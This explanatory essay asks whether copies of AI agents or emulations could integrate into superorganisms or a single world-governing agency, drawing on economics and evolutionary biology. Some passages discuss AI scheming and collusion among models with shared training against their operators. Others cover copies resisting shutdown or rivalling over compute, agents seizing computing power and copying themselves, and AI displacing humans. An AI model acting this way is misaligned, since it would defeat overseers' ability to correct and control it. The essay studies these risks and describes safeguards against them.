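*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) makes a similar argument about emulations, programs that mimic a human brain closely enough to do a person's work. An owner could save an emulation at its most productive, make a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Most people would object to being such a copy, so Shulman expects competition to favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for shared aims. *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman, 2010)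 extends the idea to intelligent software in general.

*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) applies the argument to companies. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less anything a person can.) Companies gain from being large, but coordination costs rise faster than the number of employees, so companies eventually stop growing. If all the workers were AGIs that shared the chief executive's aims, most of these costs would disappear. On efficiency grounds alone, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy.

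In the 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines copies of Google's chief executive replacing its 30,000 middle managers. The copies would review every change to the company's software and answer every customer's message, while a central version absorbed what they learned. Patel expects almost no miscommunication, because the copies would exchange their internal states directly. He gives himself only a 25 percent chance of being roughly right.

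Shulman and Dai argue mostly from shared motives, so much of the case for tighter integration doesn't depend on bandwidth. The company Dai describes would gain little from faster messages if its workers had different aims.

Evidence from human groups supports only part of the first premise. Speech is slow, and nobody can copy a memory into another person's head. But people have built societies of many millions with nested groups, offices and records, so the number of relationships one person can maintain does not set a fixed limit on integration. Conflicts of interest have also caused some of the worst failures, such as the false harvest reports in China in 1958.

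### A thousand times the capacity

Suppose each member's capacity rose a thousandfold. If every member has to follow every pair, Johnson's limit would rise from 15 pairs, a group of six, to 15,000 pairs, a group of about 173. If each member handles only its own links, the limit would rise from 5 links to 5,000.

| Capacity compared with a person's | Largest leaderless group if every member follows every pair | Largest leaderless group if each member handles only its own links |
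|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 173 | about 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,477 | about 5 million |

When every member keeps track of every pair of members, the capacity each one needs grows with about the square of the group's size, so doubling the group requires about four times the capacity. A leaderless group of a million would need agents with 33 billion times a person's capacity, or 200,000 times if each agent handled only its own links.

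The table starts from Johnson's six. If his threshold partly reflects the difficulty of taking turns in conversation, the threshold for agents that can all write at once might be higher. The table also assumes that a link between agents is no more demanding than one between people. Agents that sent each other their whole working memory instead of short messages could use up all the extra capacity without adding any members.

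Extra capacity helps more in a chain of command. A hierarchy of 36 million agents needs ten levels with a span of control of six, but only two with a span of 6,000. If each step loses a tenth of an instruction, 35 percent survives ten steps and 81 percent survives two, so a flatter hierarchy would greatly reduce control loss.

But 6,000 subordinates form about 18 million pairs, and any pair might have plans that clash. If the superior has to check every pair, a thousandfold increase in capacity raises the span only to 173, and the hierarchy needs four levels. Someone must still decide who reports to whom and which clashes to look for. In *AGIs as collectives*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo likewise expects a group of AGIs to need structures and norms for sharing information, though he adds that the group could redesign them to improve how information flows. A group that could try a new structure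 every hour might find a good one much sooner than a human organisation that reorganises every few years.

### Shared memory and limited attention

Copying a memory takes much less work than using it. Suppose 1,000 agents each write a 1,000-token note every hour, and each agent reads all the notes. Every hour, each agent reads a million tokens and the group reads a billion. With 10,000 agents, each reads 10 million and the group reads 100 billion. Ten times as many agents do a hundred times as much reading, because total reading grows with the square of the group's size, much as the number of pairs does.

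One solution is for an agent to condense the notes. If it reduces 10 million tokens to 10,000, the others can read the result quickly, but they see only a thousandth of the material. The summarising agent has to guess what the others will need, much like an official who summarises provincial reports for a minister. Another solution is to leave the notes in a database for agents to search. That takes little effort, but an agent will look for a useful note only if it suspects one exists.

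Developers could also train the model on everything the copies have learned, so that each new copy starts with that knowledge. Patel's central chief executive would learn partly this way. This is the clearest advantage over people, who have to teach each new generation from the beginning. But training takes time and computing power, and lessons from different places can conflict. For example, a sales tactic that works in one country might offend customers in another.

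More information can also make an agent worse at its job. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) argues that recent reading can change a language-model agent's identity more easily than a person's. An accountant who spends a morning reading marketing reports is still an accountant, but an agent whose memory is full of them might lose track of its task.

The economist Robin Hanson raised a different problem in *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply to Shulman on the blog Overcoming Bias. Copies that adapt to different jobs may be impossible to merge back into one mind. The copy that does best on average may also be worse at each job than a specialist.

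This objection is stronger against emulations than against today's language models. Bostrom himself wrote that swapping memories requires a standard format, which the first emulations would lack. Copies of a language model with the same weights (the numbers set during training) already have one. But if developers train some copies for accounting and others for chemistry, their internal states may no longer match. A collective would have to give up some specialisation to keep its memories easy to share.

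Some knowledge also goes out of date too quickly to share. An agent in a warehouse may know that a shelf is empty, but by the time a billion copies have synchronised, someone may have filled it. It may be better to let that agent decide what to order than to tell every copy about the shelf. Patel acknowledges that whole firms have a related problem, because their internal plans need an outside check, such as profit and loss, and a very large firm could lose touch with its market.

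### Delay, computing costs and shared mistakes

Bostrom compares nerve signals, which travel at up to 120 metres per second, with light, which travels at 300 million. If a signal and its reply must take no more than 10 milliseconds, two parts of a system can be at most 60 centimetres apart when connected by nerves, or 1,500 kilometres apart when connected by light. A computer the size of a small planet could therefore be as closely connected as a brain by this measure, although distance matters more to faster agents.

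But London and Sydney are about 17,000 kilometres apart, so even light needs 0.11 seconds to travel there and back. A person would hardly notice that delay, but for an agent that thinks a thousand times as fast, it would be like waiting almost two minutes for each reply. Agents on different continents would have a reason to settle many things locally, just as distant governors did.

Patel writes that only the number of chips would limit the bandwidth of an AI chief executive. But much of the capacity from extra chips comes as more copies, which somebody has to keep consistent. Thirty thousand copies form about 450 million pairs, and even two copies with identical judgement can contradict each other if neither knows what the other is doing. For example, one might promise a customer a feature that the other has just cancelled.

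Copies of a model are cheap to produce. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* explains that a developer with twice the computing power can run twice as many copies and also train a better model, which more than doubles output if prices stay the same. This gives developers a reason to run many copies of one model, but it doesn't make the copies easier to coordinate. The most important decisions would also still be expensive. Patel thinks it could be worthwhile for a firm like Google to spend $100 billion a year running its central decision-maker.

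Copies are also poor at catching each other's mistakes. If each checker misses a certain kind of error 10 percent of the time, three independent checkers will all miss it only 0.1 percent of the time, but three copies with the same blind spot may all miss it 10 percent of the time. If half of the misses come from shared blind spots, adding more copies cannot bring the rate below 5 percent.

Different models would be better at checking each other's work, but they would find it harder to exchange internal states and might have different aims. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* notes that problems such as scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, are more likely to occur together in models with a shared training history. Such models might also have similar unwanted goals and so be more inclined to work together against the people who run them, which means that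 a highly integrated collective could still be outside anyone's control.

Some people who expect tight integration still see reasons to limit bandwidth. Ngo suggests that slower communication between agents could make a collective easier for people to understand. Patel mentions in a footnote that agents might do better to keep exchanging tokens, because compressing a thought can make it more useful.

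### Do copies want the same things?

A copy of an AI agent can include only the model's weights, the weights and the instructions, or the entire conversation so far as well. *How to Count AIs* (2026) imagines an agent that starts seventeen instances of itself and asks whether they are one agent or seventeen. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) ties an agent's role and goals to things like its instructions, its memory and the output of its tools.

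Two agents with identical weights can have opposite aims. One might faithfully represent the buyer of a house and the other the seller. Faster communication would let them exchange offers sooner, but it wouldn't make them agree on a price. Many people already use copies of the same few models for conflicting purposes, so copies of a model do not automatically form one collective.

The best reply is that agents inside one organisation can all have the same principal, so their different tasks need not create a conflict, even when the tasks compete for resources. Andrew Bourke's review *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* describes a similar case in animals, which it calls a trade-off, not a conflict. An animal has to divide its resources between survival and reproduction, but its body cells and reproductive cells are genetically identical, apart from new mutations, so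 they have the same evolutionary interest in how it does so. Similarly, a research agent and a sales agent might both ask for more computing power while caring only about the success of the whole firm. They could still disagree about which use would help more, but neither would have a reason to lie.

Shulman also proposed ways to keep the copies' aims the same. The owners of a saved emulation could test its loyalty in staged situations before copying it. Each copy would work for a short time, and a fresh copy would replace it before its values had time to change.

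Hanson doubts that it would be easy to keep copies' values the same. Values may be hard to separate from the rest of a mind, so a copy that adapts to local conditions may also come to value different things. Frequently replacing copies prevents this but discards what they have learned. A copy could leave notes for its successor, but these can also pass on its changed values, for example through a remark that nothing matters more than this month's sales. Hanson also points out that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate badly.

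Identical values can even produce conflict if they refer to the agent that holds them. Two copies that each want to keep running become rivals if only one computer is available. Shulman suggests that copies could avoid this, because someone who expects to be copied, and cares equally about all the future copies, has a reason to make them care equally about each other.

How tightly AI agents integrate may also depend on what each agent regards as itself. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive if their body were destroyed and an exact copy built elsewhere. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports that versions of a model tried to protect whichever attribute they identified with. The researchers then told a model that it would be shut down and that either an identical deployment or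 an unrelated model would take over its work. An agent that identified with its objective might see no loss in handing over to a copy, while one that identified with its current conversation might resist. *The Pando Problem* warns that many ideas about AI, including scheming and goal preservation, borrow assumptions about individuality from human experience.

Copies seem most likely to share goals when one principal controls them all, their tasks are short and they are reset regularly. They seem much less likely to share goals when they work for different people and keep separate memories for years. Even then, institutions could help them cooperate somewhat. Hanson thinks contracts, trade and property rights could provide most of the benefits Shulman expects from shared values. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for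 its computer.

### The test from major transitions

An AI collective could be much more integrated than a human society without becoming a new individual in the biological sense. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* explains that once such a transition is complete, natural selection acts on the whole instead of on each part separately.

Tight integration requires keeping competition among the parts in check. Bourke explains that conflict arose even among clonal cells. As bodies gained more cells, mutations that could cause cancer became a danger, and organisms needed ways to control them. In some ants, bees and wasps, workers stop each other from producing male offspring, which biologists call worker policing. Neither cancer control nor worker policing depends on the parts exchanging more information.

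In one of Bourke's examples, more information would probably increase conflict within the colony. When a queen has mated with several males, her colony contains both full sisters and half-sisters. Workers could gain in evolutionary terms by raising their full sisters as the next queens, but they don't because they cannot tell the two apart. AI agents that know each other in detail might similarly find chances to favour some members over others, which less informed agents would miss.

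For AI agents, the nearest equivalent of reproduction is copying, so it matters who decides which agents to copy. A 2026 paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, whose abstract appears in The Living Library, compares a "breeder" scenario, in which people choose what to select for and control reproduction, with an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection comes from an open environment. An owner who controls all copying can prevent agents from competing to multiply. In an open environment, agents that seized computing power and copied themselves could spread even if they damaged the collective, much as a cancer does.

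Szathmáry, a biologist who helped develop the theory of major transitions, warned in a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that AI could replace or dominate humans in a new major transition. The researchers recommend that humans have complete control over the reproduction of AI systems. Their warning applies even if the agents never form one integrated body, because a population of competing agents could also displace people.

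Nejad Kourki objected that human societies typically don't reproduce as groups, but AI firms could meet this condition. Patel points out that human firms can't copy themselves because they consist of people, whereas an owner could copy a successful team of AIs, or an entire AI firm, including everything its members know. Investors could then make more copies of the best firms, so selection would act on firms. But if a rival could steal a good agent and copy it elsewhere, selection would also continue among the members.

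A collective that suppressed all independent behaviour might produce fewer new ideas. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, note that intelligent parts are more useful to a group but simple ones are easier to control. Parts often become simpler during major evolutionary transitions. Social insects with specialised castes, for example, have evolved smaller brains. Human culture has developed differently so far, since people remain intelligent individuals who move between overlapping groups. Evolution may be a poor guide to AI collectives, however, because engineers can try to train agents to be both clever and loyal.

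Integration can also be complete in some activities and weak in others. *The geometry of evolutionary conflict* discusses the suggestion that an insect colony is a superorganism only in activities that cause no conflict. Workers have little reason to disagree about gathering food, but they may have strong evolutionary conflicts over how much of it to feed to males and how much to females. An AI collective might likewise pool all its search results while its members competed over computing power.

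### One collective or a world with only one

Some writers go further and expect a single collective to govern the world. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses "singleton" for a world in which one top-level decision-making agency can prevent threats to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory. He thought such a world would, more likely than not, eventually develop.

A singleton can be loosely integrated. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, whose citizens could pursue very different goals. The world could also contain a thousand tightly integrated AI firms, none of which controls the others, so evidence that copies work well together inside one firm would be weak evidence for a singleton.

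Shulman's argument relies on competition. He described two powers, each able to destroy the other in a surprise attack but certain to lose 90 percent of its own population in return. A superorganism could accept a loss that ordinary people would see as a disaster, because it could soon replace the lost copies. Such groups might therefore take risks that other societies would not. Dai also expects competition to matter, and thinks some countries might put all their productive resources under one AGI to overtake their rivals.

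Hanson replies that organisms and firms share values much more successfully on a small scale than on a large one. Even if emulations made it easier to share values, he would expect somewhat larger organisations rather than a single worldwide one. Patel expects much larger firms than today's but does not think a single firm must take over the economy, partly because even a very efficient firm needs a market to test it.

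In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. They expect the next to come from billions of people and AI agents working together, and think the idea of a single giant mind is almost certainly wrong. The agents they describe can split into copies and recombine, but still need institutions with defined roles, and systems with different values to audit each other.

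The history of human groups is weaker evidence about AI collectives than it seems, because no human society could copy a mind. The case for outside auditors is stronger, since copies of one model may share the same faults.

Rival collectives could also cooperate without merging. Shulman suggests that two superorganisms could enforce a treaty with joint teams of inspectors, copied from both sides. The inspectors would send only short, public messages, to prevent secret codes. They would also regularly return to an earlier saved state, erasing what they had learned so that neither side could use it to plan an attack. With these safeguards, both sides could let the teams into their territory.
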